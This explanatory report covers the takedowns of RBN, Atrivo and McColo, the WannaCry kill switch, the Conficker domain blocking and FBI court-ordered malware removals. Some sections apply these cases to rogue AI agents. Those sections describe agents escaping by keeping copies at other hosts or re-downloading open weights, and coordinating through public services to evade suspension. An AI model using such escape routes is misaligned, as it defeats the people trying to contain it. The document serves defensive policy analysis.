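The Russian Business Network (RBN) went offline in 2007, a year before Atrivo and McColo, though writers often group the three together. It hosted websites dealing in spam, identity theft and child pornography. According to Dark Reading's *Russian Business Network Disappears* (2007), researchers at the security firm Trend Micro saw the RBN's addresses vanish at about 7 p.m. Pacific time on 6 November 2007.

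It is not certain who cut off the Russian Business Network (RBN). Trend Micro guessed that its upstream carriers had done it. SC Magazine reported that two carriers in Britain, Tiscali and then Connections 4 London, had dropped RBN, but neither company confirmed this. Don Jackson of the security firm SecureWorks said in ASIS International's *Russian Cybercrooks Adopt Lower Profile* (2008) that Britain's Serious Organised Crime Agency had prompted Tiscali to act. If he is right, a public body started the first of these cuts, though informally.

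Jackson also said that an insider gave RBN two days' warning, which it used to register addresses in a Chinese network. Computerworld's *Russian Business Network Goes Decentralized* (2007) described RBN moving to servers in China and shutting them down within days. The anti-spam organisation Spamhaus doubted the Chinese connection. Its *RBN as Chinese as Caviar & Borscht* (2007) found that the new addresses carried Chinese company names but came from Europe's address registry and ran through the same upstream network as before. Jackson said RBN then spread to servers in Turkey, Saudi Arabia and India.

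### Atrivo, September 2008

Atrivo, also called Intercage, was a hosting company in Concord, California. In *Internet Vigilantism*, a post on CircleID, the network-monitoring firm Renesys counted ten upstream carriers for Atrivo in a single year, few of which had stayed long.

At the end of August 2008, the *Washington Post* published a story about the criminals among Atrivo's customers. Within days, Ferguson (2008) praised the carrier Global Crossing in *GLBX De-Peers Intercage* for dropping Atrivo. By 12 September, Atrivo had found a new carrier, Pacific Internet Exchange. In *New Intercage upstream*, Owen (2008) quoted that carrier's published terms to other operators. The terms allowed Pacific Internet Exchange to end a peering arrangement without a reason at 30 days' notice, or to disconnect a peer at once for serious problems.

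Pacific Internet Exchange cut Atrivo off on the night of 20 to 21 September, leaving it with no carrier. Atrivo's owner, Emil Kacperski, wrote that there had been no complaints for weeks and blamed pressure from the larger carrier NTT. Thomas (2008) asked in *Atrivo/Intercage* what would happen to the company's many legitimate customers, and Kacperski said only that he was sorry for them.

About two days later another carrier, United Layer, connected Atrivo to the internet again. Spamhaus dates Atrivo's shutdown to October, presumably because this connection also failed. Ferguson had warned on 21 September that many of Atrivo's address blocks had already moved to other hosts, so by October disconnecting the company was much less effective. Investigators later told Spamhaus that many of the control servers at McColo had come from Atrivo.

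### McColo, 11 November 2008

McColo kept its servers in an office tower in San Jose, California. Krebs (2008) explains in *How Can So Much Spam Come From One Place?* that these servers gave orders to hundreds of thousands of infected PCs, which sent most of the spam.

Krebs, a *Washington Post* reporter, spent four months gathering evidence from security companies. On Monday 10 November he sent it to the carriers that handled more than 90% of McColo's connection. Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric cut McColo off at about 4:30 p.m. Eastern time on Tuesday 11 November. The mail-filtering company IronPort saw the connection fail at the same time (1:30 p.m. Pacific), although Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* gives the date as 12 November.

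Global Crossing refused to comment. Benny Ng of Hurricane Electric said his company had lacked an overall picture until it saw the *Post*'s report. The blacklists it monitored, which list addresses that send spam, did not flag McColo's control servers. John Bambenek of the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, doubted that either carrier had been unaware. Spamhaus says it and others had been warning about McColo for several years.

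### How far spam fell

Filtering companies gave reporters the first estimates of the drop in spam, published in Krebs's *Host of Internet Spam Groups is Cut Off*, Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* (2008) and Claburn's *Spam Volume Drops When ISPs Terminate McColo* (2008). Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year in spam, added a figure from its own filtering service. In *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet* (2009), Mori, Esquivel and colleagues studied mail records from a company in Tokyo and a scientific research network.

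| Source | Fall in spam | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 70% | Mail to its business customers |
| IronPort, in Krebs | About 66% | Level on the evening of the cut |
| IronPort, in Computerworld | More than 40% | Reported the day after |
| Claburn | About 60% | 11.9 messages a second over 24 hours, against 30.1 the month before |
| Spamhaus | About 60% | Delivery attempts, before any filtering |
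| Mori and colleagues | 40–50% | Mail at two sites over several months |

Spamhaus found published figures for the fall in spam after McColo was cut off ranging from 5% to 90%, and attributes most of the spread to where people measured. A mail system rejects much botnet spam before examining its content, so a company that counts only what gets past those early checks misses most of the fall. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, found evidence for this at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Before the cut, the provider rejected up to 900,000 messages a day because they went to addresses that didn't exist, and afterwards it rejected about 50,000.

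Mori and colleagues had no mail records from the Tokyo company between August and December 2008, so for that company they compared spring and summer with the following winter, and other things may have changed in between. Still, nearly everyone who counted delivery attempts saw them fall by around half or more.

### Reconnection and Srizbi's recovery

McColo's servers were still running, so the company needed only one willing carrier to get back online. On Saturday 15 November it got a connection through a bandwidth reseller to Telia, a Swedish carrier with equipment in San Jose. Telia withdrew it by the next day under pressure from researchers. The security firm FireEye estimated that in the meantime the operators of one botnet, Rustock, had regained control of 10,000 to 15,000 of their 100,000 infected machines. Joe Stewart of SecureWorks said in Computerwoche's *Hosting firm takedown bags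 500,000 bots* that Rustock's machines had no other way to find a new control server.

The Srizbi botnet was larger. Mori and colleagues estimated its size from the infected machines that contacted both the Tokyo company and the University of Wisconsin on the same day:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{N_A \, N_B}{N_{AB}}$$

Here *N_A* and *N_B* are the numbers of infected machines seen at each site, and *N_AB* is the number seen at both. If the machines choose their targets at random, the share of Wisconsin's visitors that also appear in Tokyo equals Tokyo's share of the whole botnet. This method gave an estimate of 210,000 to 275,000 machines a day in April 2008. The true number was probably higher, because very active machines were more likely to reach both sites, which inflates the overlap and lowers the estimate.

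Srizbi also had a fallback for machines that lost contact with McColo. They tried other domain names from a domain-generation algorithm (code that computes a changing list of names), and anyone who registered one of those names could give the machines orders. FireEye worked out the names and registered a couple of hundred of them to keep the operators out. It had to buy every name because the operators needed only one. *McColo and SPAM* (Brunner-Williams, 2008) quotes a report in which FireEye researcher Fengmin Gong said the company stopped because it could not afford to go on.

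The operators soon registered domain names and set up servers in Estonia. Some 100,000 infected machines could reach these servers for about 13 hours, according to The Register (2008). The Estonian host then went offline, reportedly because a larger carrier demanded it, but a server in Frankfurt was still sending commands in late November.

Even so, Srizbi never regained its former strength. Mori and colleagues saw it return after about two weeks, but only in a newer version that spread less widely. Its share of the Tokyo company's spam fell from 30–45% before the cut to 2–8% in early 2009. The spammers moved to other botnets, and spam levels rose again without Srizbi.

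By late January Google's spam volume had risen 156% from its low point, which, after a 70% fall, put it at about 77% of the old level. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) reports a full return in the second half of March, a little over four months after the cut. If growth was steady between those dates, the cut spared Google's customers roughly six weeks' worth of spam. Google sells spam filtering and had a reason to stress the recovery, but *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (DiBenedetto, Massey and colleagues, 2009) also found that volume had returned to its old level.

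Google thought that spammers were now building sturdier botnets and running them below capacity to avoid exposing another host. Later cuts reduced spam for less time. According to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010), spam recovered in under a month after a host called 3FN went offline in June 2009, and in two days after the loss of another, Real Host.

### The court order against 3FN

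The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, got 3FN disconnected by suing its owner, Pricewert, for unfair practices. It accused the company of distributing malicious software and hosting the servers that controlled botnets. On 2 June 2009 a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted a temporary order without first hearing Pricewert. According to the court's *Order Appointing Temporary Receiver* (2009), the temporary order required data centres and upstream carriers to disconnect Pricewert's computers and suspend its addresses. It also froze the company's assets.

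The secrecy was meant to let criminal investigators seize Pricewert's equipment and logs by surprise, according to *US shuts 'criminal' internet service provider* (Menn, 2009). The FTC had acted within weeks of receiving its information, and Menn describes this as the first time it had sued an internet provider and immediately shut it down.

Other people who used Pricewert's servers then wrote to the court. Two of them asked to testify about changing the order. The judge refused but left open hearing them later. On 15 June he replaced the temporary order with a preliminary injunction and appointed a receiver, an independent person to take charge of the company's property. The following May, the FTC (2010) announced a permanent ban, with instructions to sell the company's assets.

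### Carriers acting without a judge

Techdirt's *Do We Really Want An Internet Run By Lynch Mobs?* (2008) objected to how McColo and Atrivo went offline. It argued that carriers that act on outside pressure may pick the wrong target or cut off innocent customers, who then have little recourse. It added that a criminal who loses an American host may move to a country where it is harder to get the police interested.

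A contributor to the researchers' report on McColo, signing as "ferg", replied in the comments that the carriers had acted within their contracts. He and his colleagues had watched the same criminals for more than two years and passed what they found to law enforcement at many levels. McColo had never been charged, and a federal official told Krebs that it was hard to build a case that would convince a jury that the company was complicit. Computerworld's *McColo takedown* quotes Earl Zmijewski of Renesys, who preferred the rule of law but said that private action was perhaps "the only option".

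That reply is a convincing defence of what happened to McColo, but a weaker defence of the method, because the 3FN case showed seven months later that a public agency could act within weeks by suing under consumer law, without proving a crime to a jury. The court also ordered the disconnection before hearing objections, but 3FN's customers could at least write to a judge. Private disconnections may also damage investigations. Spamhaus assumed that McColo's disappearance had sidelined any police inquiry into its customers, whereas the FTC timed its action against 3FN to help a police inquiry.

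### Two carriers, and botnets with fallbacks

McColo was an unusually good chokepoint because several of the largest botnets depended on it and two companies controlled nearly all of its connection. Once those companies had the evidence, they cut it off in a day. The shutdown did much less to prevent replacement, since Srizbi had a fallback and spammers could rent other botnets. The collateral damage fell mainly on McColo's own customers, whereas closing a port affects people with no link to the offender. The carriers could drop McColo under their contracts, but they had no authority to stop Telia from taking it on.

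### Hosts that ignore complaints about agents

A company that rents out servers or GPUs (the processors that run most AI models) might likewise ignore complaints about an agent on its machines. Mainstream cloud companies can suspend the account themselves, so depeering matters mainly for hosts that won't.

The effect of depeering would depend on where the agent's parts ran. If the host ran only the model, the agent would lose inference until it found another model. If the host ran only the program, the program could no longer send requests to the model. If both ran on the same machine, the agent could keep choosing actions, but they would have no effect outside the host's network. This assumes the agent has no copy elsewhere. A copy at another host would serve the same purpose as Srizbi's fallback domains.

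Evidence would be hard to collect in time. Ng called the abuse at McColo "nearly imperceptible" from the carrier's side, and an agent's encrypted web requests would be no easier to spot. Victims or the model's provider would have to trace separate attacks to one host, which took Krebs four months. A GPU-rental company might also have thousands of honest customers and one dangerous agent. The FTC accused 3FN of recruiting criminals, and a court or carrier would find it harder to justify cutting off a company that was merely careless.

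For such a company, the threat of depeering would probably be more useful than depeering itself. A carrier could demand that the company suspend one account or lose its connection, and suspending the account would spare the other customers. The threat is weak if the company can easily find another carrier, as Atrivo repeatedly did. Even a short reconnection, like McColo's, which lasted a day at most, could be enough for an agent to escape. An agent running on an open-weight model would need to move only its own program and the record of its work, since it could download the model again elsewhere.

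## Domain names and registrars in the WannaCry and Conficker outbreaks

The Conficker worm appeared ten days after McColo went offline in November 2008. It checked a changing list of domain names for instructions, as Srizbi did after McColo's shutdown. Stopping it took a coalition of software companies, researchers and domain registries. The WannaCry worm of 2017 had a domain name in its code, and one person stopped it by registering that name.

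### Registrars, registries and ICANN

The last part of a domain name, such as .com or .fr, is its top-level domain. Each top-level domain has a registry, the organisation that keeps the master list of its names. Registrars sell names to the public and enter them on that list. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit body, coordinates the system. It has contracts with the registries of generic domains such as .com and .org, and it accredits the registrars that sell names under them. The registries of country domains such as .fr generally have no formal relationship with ICANN, as SecurityWeek notes, and often have to follow local law.

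A registrar can suspend a domain name it has sold, and a registry can remove any name under its domain or refuse to let anyone register it. The server the name pointed to keeps running, but software that relies on the name can no longer find it.

Defenders can also register a domain name and point it at a sinkhole, a server they control that receives the traffic infected machines send to that name. The worm's operator then cannot use the name to send commands, and the defenders get a list of the IP addresses that contact the server, which internet providers can use to find infected customers.

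### WannaCry's unregistered name

WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. It spread by itself through a flaw in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had patched two months before the attack. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) into the attack's effect on England's health service says WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries on 12 May 2017.

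Lee, Mercer and colleagues, of Cisco's research group Talos, and Mackenzie, in *WannaCry Aftershock*, describe what happened on each new machine.

1. An infected computer contacted the machine through port 445, which Windows uses for file sharing. If the machine lacked the patch, the worm copied itself across and started running.
2. The new copy requested a web page from a long nonsense domain name, which looked as though someone had run their fingers along a keyboard.
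3. If the request failed, the copy began attacking other machines and unpacked a second program, which encrypted the files and displayed a demand for $300 in Bitcoin.
4. If the request succeeded, the copy exited.

At first nobody had registered the name, so every request failed and every copy went on to step 3. Once somebody registered it and pointed it to a server, new copies got an answer at step 2 and exited before encrypting anything or attacking another machine.

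The registration could not restore the encrypted files on machines that had already passed step 2, because the new server had no key to unlock them. It did help to stop those machines from spreading the worm, because WannaCry repeated the check each time Windows restarted. In England the worm locked 34 NHS trusts (the bodies that run hospitals) out of their devices. Of these trusts, 29 were in two regions that NHS England believes the worm reached early in the day. The National Audit Office also counted 21 trusts whose systems contacted the domain without locking anyone out. Some may have caught the worm after the registration, and others may only have been checking the domain as part of their security work.

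### How far the rescue was luck

Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic who wrote as MalwareTech, registered the WannaCry domain. In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017), he says he got home at about 2:30 p.m., obtained a copy of the worm, saw it look up an unregistered domain and bought that domain. He expected it to belong to a control server and wanted to count the infected machines. That evening an employee misread the code and told him that the registration had caused the encryption. To check, Hutchins ran the worm twice on a test machine, and it encrypted his files only when the domain was blocked.

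Hutchins's employer, Kryptos Logic, disputes that he registered the kill-switch domain by accident. Its *WannaCry* (2017) points out that finding such names was his job and that he had registered several thousand in the previous year. Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, adds that the practice is so common that somebody was bound to register this one. Both are right about the registration, but Hutchins was lucky that it stopped the worm. Registering an ordinary control domain would have let him count victims while the worm kept spreading.

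Nobody outside the group that wrote WannaCry knows why the check was there. Hutchins thinks it was a botched test for a sandbox, an isolated machine on which researchers study malware. Some sandboxes answer every web request, even for names that don't exist, so an answer from an unregistered name would be a sign that the worm should hide its behaviour. Another program, Necurs, makes the same test with five random names and exits only if they all lead to the same address, so registering one name would not have stopped it. Others think WannaCry's creators wanted a way to halt the worm themselves. Grooten finds neither explanation satisfactory, because there are much better ways to detect a sandbox or halt a worm.

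WannaCry's domain was the reverse of a chokepoint, because the worm didn't need it to spread and defenders stopped the worm by putting the domain online rather than taking it down. They then had to keep it online. Attackers flooded the sinkhole with traffic, some of it from the Mirai botnet, and Kryptos Logic worked through the night to keep the server up. Some internet providers and firewall operators may have blocked the domain because it looked malicious, which would have put their own users at greater risk.

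Kryptos Logic estimates that the registration averted 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections in two weeks. This estimate can count the same computer more than once, since the worm could attack an unpatched machine repeatedly. The company saw about 727,000 internet addresses that probably belonged to victims, and it estimated the number of machines at 2 to 3 million.

Registering the domain name stopped only copies of WannaCry that still checked for it. Check Point's *WannaCry* (2017) reports a new version that checked a different name, which the company had registered by 15 May. The day before, researchers had found a version with no check, but the archive holding its encryption program was corrupt. Mackenzie later examined 2,725 distinct versions from attacks on customers of the security firm Sophos in late 2018. All bypassed the check, and all had a corrupt archive. Someone had edited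 the finished program, in many cases just deleting the name or changing its last two letters. Anyone could have made the same edit to a working copy, and it was a second, bigger piece of luck that no such version spread widely.

### Conficker's daily lists

Conficker began spreading on 21 November 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. It built a botnet and, like Srizbi, used a domain-generation algorithm to find its operators' servers.

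Every machine infected with Conficker computed the same list of 250 meaningless domain names each day and tried to contact them every three hours. The first version, Conficker A, used five top-level domains, and Conficker B, released in late December, used eight. The operators could compute the same list, register one or two of the names and wait for the machines to connect. Researchers soon worked out the algorithm and could also compute the lists in advance. But the machines accepted only files carrying the operators' digital signature, so a defender who registered a name could receive connections but not send commands.

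*Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), written for ICANN, describes how the blocking began. A small company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 names a day, enough to cover 250 for each of the two versions, largely at its own expense. On 28 January 2009 the company asked ICANN for help with the fees, and on 3 February ICANN, the FBI, security researchers and the registries that ran .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz met in Atlanta. The registries agreed to block the names themselves. ICANN agreed to approach the country registries and to waive its fees, which nobody had asked it to do before. China's registry also agreed to block names under .cn, though some analysts say it took over names that already had owners without investigating them first.

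The coalition called itself the Conficker Working Group. CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009) says the group pointed the domain names at six sinkholes.

The operators responded within weeks. A new version, which the group called Conficker C, would generate 50,000 names a day from 1 April 2009. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) puts the number of top-level domains at 110, most of them belonging to countries. ICANN's staff had less than a month to find someone with authority at each registry, and some of their contact details were wrong. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it, and some refused to act without a court order. Because the list changed every day, even a one-day wait for a judge could leave names open to registration.

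Conficker's randomly generated domain names sometimes matched real ones. Its list for 13 March included a domain owned by Southwest Airlines, and millions of infected machines might have overwhelmed the airline's website. The airline redirected the domain to one of the group's sinkholes. The group also shut down a few legitimate sites by mistake but restored them promptly.

### One open name against thousands of blocked ones

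As with Srizbi, the operators of versions A and B needed only one open name, which would connect them to every infected machine online that day. If *q* is the chance of missing any particular name and *N* is the number of names, the chance of missing none is

$$P = (1-q)^N$$

At 500 names a day, March 2009 had 15,500 names. If mistakes are independent, the group could miss no more than about one name in 147,000 to have a 90% chance of a perfect month. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review of the effort, gives the number missed that month as two in one passage and three in another. That is roughly one in 5,000 to 8,000, a very low error rate for volunteers who mostly did this on top of full-time jobs, but it still let machines upgrade to version C, and nearly a million eventually did.

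Version C changed the odds for both sides. Each machine tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 names, so a single registered name would reach about 1% of machines a day. If the operators held *m* names, and each machine chose at random, the share they could expect to reach was about

$$1 - 0.99^{m}$$

The operators would have needed 69 names to reach half the machines in a day. A single mistake by the defenders therefore mattered less than before, but the defenders now had to avoid mistakes in more than 100 countries. Piscitello concludes that blocking names does not scale, because the operators can lengthen the list far more easily than registries can keep up.

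Version C also let infected machines pass updates directly to one another, so an update that reached a few of them could spread to the rest without a domain name. Some members of the group suspected that the 50,000 names were meant mainly to waste the defenders' time.

### Control denied, machines still infected

The US Department of Homeland Security paid for The Rendon Group's review, which draws on interviews with 15 members of the working group. Nearly all of them thought they had kept the operators from controlling the botnet. They were much more critical of the effort to clean infected machines, using terms such as "absolute failure" and "barely even touched". A year after Conficker appeared, versions A and B were still on an estimated 5 to 13 million computers.

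The members were judging their own work and also commented on the draft. Their first verdict holds up for versions A and B, whose operators are not known to have regained control after March, but it is weaker for version C. According to the review, the group blocked every name on 1 April, which is hard to reconcile with the review's report that a few registries thought local law forbade them to take part. In any case, a week later the operators used the direct connections between machines to install a spam program and a fake antivirus product on computers running version C, which the domain blocks could not prevent.

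It is also uncertain whether the blocks protected the other machines. The review notes that the operators did not seem to try their hardest, and some interviewees thought a determined operator would have found a gap. Publicity may have scared the operators off, or they may have been satisfied with a quick profit.

The blocks also had to continue for as long as machines stayed infected. By mid-2010 the group had blocked several million names, and some country registries had said they would stop cooperating on version C. Many members wished they had planned for a long campaign from the start.

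### Moving the target

Defenders have also used domain names and addresses to protect a worm's intended victim. In July 2001, machines infected with Code Red were due to flood the White House website with traffic. The worm's code contained the site's numeric address instead of its domain name, so administrators avoided the flood by moving the site to another address. In August 2003, Blaster was going to flood windowsupdate.com. Microsoft withdrew that name, which it didn't need because the name only forwarded visitors to the real update site.

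Both moves worked because the worms couldn't look for the new location. But an agent told to send fifty thousand visitors to a website would probably search for the site's new address if the old one stopped working.

### What registrars have had to do since 2024

In 2009, registries and registrars helped voluntarily. Since April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars and registries of generic top-level domains to act promptly once they have actionable evidence that someone is using a name for DNS abuse. The term covers malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting users to fake sites) and spam that delivers any of these. The contracts set no deadline in hours.

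These duties would have covered only the few names that Conficker's operators registered, not the tens of thousands of unregistered names that made up most of the group's work. After Conficker, ICANN created a separate procedure for such cases, which lets a generic registry facing a serious threat ask to be excused from parts of its contract. Neither the duties nor the procedure applies to country registries unless they or their governments adopt similar rules.

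An AI agent may not fit the definition either. A server that sends commands to infected computers is clearly part of a botnet. But if the server sends commands to agents running on cloud accounts that their operator pays for, no computer is infected, and a registrar could reasonably doubt that the contract requires it to act.

### Domain names and the six tests

Conficker's operators needed domain names to reach versions A and B, but the worm could spread without the names. Blocking them therefore hardly changed the number of infected machines. Anyone can buy an unowned name without permission, which can be very quick. Taking control of a name that already has an owner requires action by a registrar, a registry or a court.

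Blocking domain names caused less collateral damage than most ways of cutting off a host, because each block affects one name and most of Conficker's names were gibberish that no one else wanted. The weakness of blocking was that the operators could add thousands of names by changing a few lines of code. Each top-level domain they added gave the defenders another registry to persuade, because no one had authority over all the registries.

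### When an agent needs a domain of its own

A single agent with a task needs no orders from a control server, because the model chooses each step. It depends on its own domain only in some setups. An operator might run fifty agents that collect their assignments from a server at a domain he has registered. A self-hosted model might run on one machine while the agents that use it run elsewhere and find it by domain name. Or the task itself might require a website, such as a fake login page. In each case a registrar could suspend the domain. The fifty agents would get no new assignments, and agents cut off from their model could not choose further steps until they had another way to reach it.

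Agents can avoid this by leaving messages for one another on an ordinary public service, such as a shared document or a public code repository, as agents did in the incidents of 2026. A registrar is unlikely to suspend the service's domain name, because that would cut off millions of users to silence a few agents. The company that runs the service can delete the messages or close the account, but it first has to find them among its users' other posts, and the agents can then move to another account or service.

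Defenders also couldn't prepare for that move as they did for Conficker, whose fixed algorithm let them calculate its domain names months ahead. An agent can choose a new meeting place when it needs one, but the other agents can't predict it any better than the defenders can unless they agreed on a fallback beforehand. Closing the channel may therefore split up a group of agents, but each could continue working alone.

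## Patches and court-ordered removal from infected machines

Blocking Conficker's domain names left the worm on millions of computers. Getting rid of it meant changing the machines, by closing the hole it came in through or by deleting it. Owners normally have to do both. Since 2011, American courts have also let the government act on infected machines directly, at first only to switch the malware off and later to delete it without asking the owner.

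### Patches that came before the worm

A patch is a change to a program that corrects a flaw. Owners had six months to install the relevant patch before Slammer arrived, 29 days before Conficker and 59 days before WannaCry. Nobody counted the machines that were still unpatched when each worm arrived, but the number of infections gives a minimum of about 75,000 for Slammer and more than 200,000 for WannaCry. Conficker's 5 to 13 million infections are a poorer guide, because version B could also spread through USB sticks and guessed passwords, which the patch didn't block.

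Patches protect the machines that have them and also slow a worm's spread to the rest. Patching reduces *N*, the number of vulnerable machines in the equation for Slammer's growth, and the doubling time lengthens in proportion. If administrators had patched nine in ten of the servers that Slammer infected, the worm would have doubled about every 85 seconds instead of every 8.5. It would still have reached most of the 7,500 unpatched servers in under half an hour, less time than the quickest internet providers took to filter it.

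A patch does not remove malware from a machine that is already infected. In early 2021, hackers broke into companies' email servers through flaws in Microsoft's Exchange software that Microsoft did not yet know about. They left behind web shells, small programs that let an outsider control a server through a web address. Microsoft announced the flaws on 2 March and released patches, but these left the web shells in place, and the hackers could use them to get back in. In papers released with the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant* (2021), the FBI cited reports that the attacks may have compromised at least 60,000 Microsoft customers. Many owners removed the shells themselves, but hundreds remained on American servers at the end of March.

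In August 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that entered Windows computers through the same flaw as the Blaster worm, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. It then searched for more computers so aggressively that its traffic jammed networks, including the one shared by the US Navy and Marine Corps. The government's later removal software didn't copy itself from machine to machine and went only to machines that already had the malware.

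### Coreflood and the stop command

Coreflood was a botnet that stole banking passwords. In April 2011 federal prosecutors in Connecticut filed a civil suit against its 13 unknown operators, and the court let the prosecutors seize 29 domain names, as Krebs on Security (2011) reported. A temporary restraining order also allowed the FBI to replace the operators' servers with its own. When an infected computer in the United States connected to the FBI's server for instructions, the server sent Coreflood a command to stop running.

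The stop command lasted only until the computer restarted. Coreflood then ran again, contacted the government's server and received the same command, so the government needed a longer court order to keep the server running. Officials could have instructed Coreflood to delete itself, but Jackson of SecureWorks said in Dark Reading's *Coreflood Botnet An Attractive Target For Takedown For Many Reasons* that they chose not to because deletion might crash computers. Owners could opt out of the stop command, and the FBI planned to uninstall Coreflood only for those who agreed in writing.

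CIO's *Court order cripples Coreflood botnet, says FBI* puts the botnet at an estimated 2.3 million PCs. The government didn't know how many machines were infected, so it counted the daily requests to its servers. In the Justice Department's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011), prosecutors reported that requests from American machines had fallen by nearly 90% in nine days. But requests from abroad, where the FBI sent no stop command, also fell, by more than 75%. Much of the decline therefore probably had a cause other than the command. Coreflood could no longer update itself, so antivirus companies had time to learn to recognise it.

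The stop command gave owners time to repair their computers. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers and could repair them without data leaking out in the meantime.

The method worked because Coreflood, an old botnet, accepted commands from any server at the right address. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) noted that many newer botnets checked who was sending the commands. To control one of those, police would need the operators' keys as well as their addresses.

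### The 2016 change to Rule 41

The Coreflood orders came from a civil suit to stop fraud and the interception of communications. Prosecutors can also ask for a search warrant, but until 2016 Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure let a magistrate judge approve searches only within the judge's own district, with a few exceptions. Infected computers could be in any of the 94 federal districts, and the Justice Department argued that getting 94 warrants at once would be "impossible as a practical matter", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024).

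The department proposed a change in 2013, five months after a judge had refused to let the FBI search a computer whose location it didn't know, as Lerner (2016), in *A Warrant to Hack*, recounts. It took effect on 1 December 2016. Under the new Rule 41(b)(6)(B), one magistrate can approve remote searches across the country if three conditions hold:

1. The investigation concerns a violation of the federal law against damaging computers.
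2. Somebody has damaged the computers to be searched without authorization.
3. The computers are in at least five districts.

The law defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, so a malware infection counts as damage. A separate provision covers computers whose location someone has hidden.

The rule allows investigators to search computers and to seize or copy data, but it doesn't mention deleting it. Prosecutors have therefore treated the malware as evidence or as a tool of the crime, either of which they may seize. The committee that drafted the change left constitutional questions to later court cases.

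### From new instructions to deletion

The Emotet botnet spread through email attachments and links, so there was no single software flaw to patch. In January 2021, police outside the United States replaced a file on one of its servers. Infected machines downloaded the new file as an ordinary update. The file changed their encryption keys and swapped the operators' list of servers for one that police controlled.

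A machine got the file only if it was switched on and contacted that server. According to the Justice Department's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021), about 2,000 of the more than 45,000 infected American machines had received it by 19 February. The FBI was then seeking its fourth warrant, as a precaution in case a court treated the foreign police as its partners. Emotet stayed on the machines until 25 April, when another police update started removing it from roughly a million computers, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation*.

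Earlier that month the FBI had gone further with the Exchange servers by initiating contact itself, whereas machines infected with Coreflood or Emotet had connected to a server for instructions. The FBI connected to each web shell, entered the shell's password, copied the shell as evidence and sent a command to delete it. The Justice Department warned owners that the operation had not patched their servers or removed anything else the hackers had installed.

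QakBot, which ransomware gangs paid to use, relayed commands through a layer of infected computers. In its warrant application of 21 August 2023, the Justice Department (2023) explained how the FBI would take it over.

1. Using QakBot's own commands and keys, the FBI would replace the software on the relays with a version whose new key locked the operators out.
2. It would tell the relays to send all traffic to an FBI server.
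3. Each infected computer tried to contact the botnet every one to four minutes. When it next did so, the FBI server would tell it to download an uninstaller.

The FBI identified about 700,000 computers infected with Qakbot, but nobody has published how many it cleaned. Krebs on Security (2023) wrote of "tens of thousands" on the day of the announcement. Shadowserver's *Qakbot Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2023) describes a seized database of over 700,000 infections dating back to July 2019, and many of those machines had presumably since been cleaned or thrown away.

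The French security company Sekoia found that PlugX, a spying program used by hackers paid by the Chinese government, would delete itself on command, so the police didn't need to write an uninstaller. French police took over the program's control server, and the FBI used the command on American machines under nine successive warrants between August 2024 and 3 January 2025. The FBI probably needed so many because warrants of this kind normally last 14 days. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation*, the campaign also covered 5,539 internet addresses in ten countries.

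| Operation | Machines | Order in the United States | What the machines received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood, 2011 | Estimated 2.3 million infected | Civil restraining order, then an injunction | A command to stop running |
| Emotet, 2021 | 1.6 million identified, over 45,000 of them American | Search warrants under Rule 41 | New keys and server list, then an uninstaller |
| Exchange, 2021 | Hundreds of American servers | Rule 41(b)(6)(B) warrant | A command to delete the web shell |
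| QakBot, 2023 | 700,000 identified, 200,000 of them American | Rule 41(b)(6)(B) warrant | New relay software and an uninstaller |
| PlugX, announced 2025 | 4,258 American computers and networks cleaned | Nine warrants | PlugX's own self-delete command |

### The government in private machines

The owners of these computers were victims, and most learned only afterwards that the FBI had changed anything. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires that a warrant describe the place to be searched. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposed Changes to Rule 41* (2016) argued that a warrant for thousands of unnamed computers breaks this requirement. It also warned that any intrusion could damage poorly maintained machines in hospitals or power systems. It recommended dropping the provision for damaged computers or, failing that, requiring warrant applications to disclose the technique,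 show that it would do little harm, estimate the number of machines and prove that other methods had failed.

The later applications largely meet those requests. For QakBot, the FBI described its method step by step, estimated the number of machines and told the judge that it had tested its software and reviewed the code. The warrant barred agents from collecting the contents of communications and gave them 14 days to carry it out. For Exchange, the FBI listed the location of every shell and explained that a month of public warnings had failed to clear them. The QakBot application doesn't show that gentler methods had failed.

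According to its warrant application, the FBI already had access to much of the QakBot botnet and a list of addresses when it applied. This contradicts the objection in Techdirt's *FBI, Federal Judge Agree Fighting Botnets Means Allowing The FBI To Remotely Install Software* (2023) that the FBI probably didn't know which computers were infected, since it got the warrant four days before it broke into the botnet's central servers. Only computers with QakBot's keys could connect to its servers, so a clean machine couldn't have received the uninstaller.

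Other objections are harder to answer. The judge heard only from the government, and the assurance that the software was safe came mainly from the agency that wanted to use it. Owners might not be notified until 30 days after the operation, often through an internet provider. An American warrant has no force abroad. The FBI sent Coreflood's stop command only to machines in the United States, but it sent the QakBot uninstaller to machines in other countries too. Seven countries took part in the QakBot operation, while Shadowserver counted infections in 230 countries and territories.

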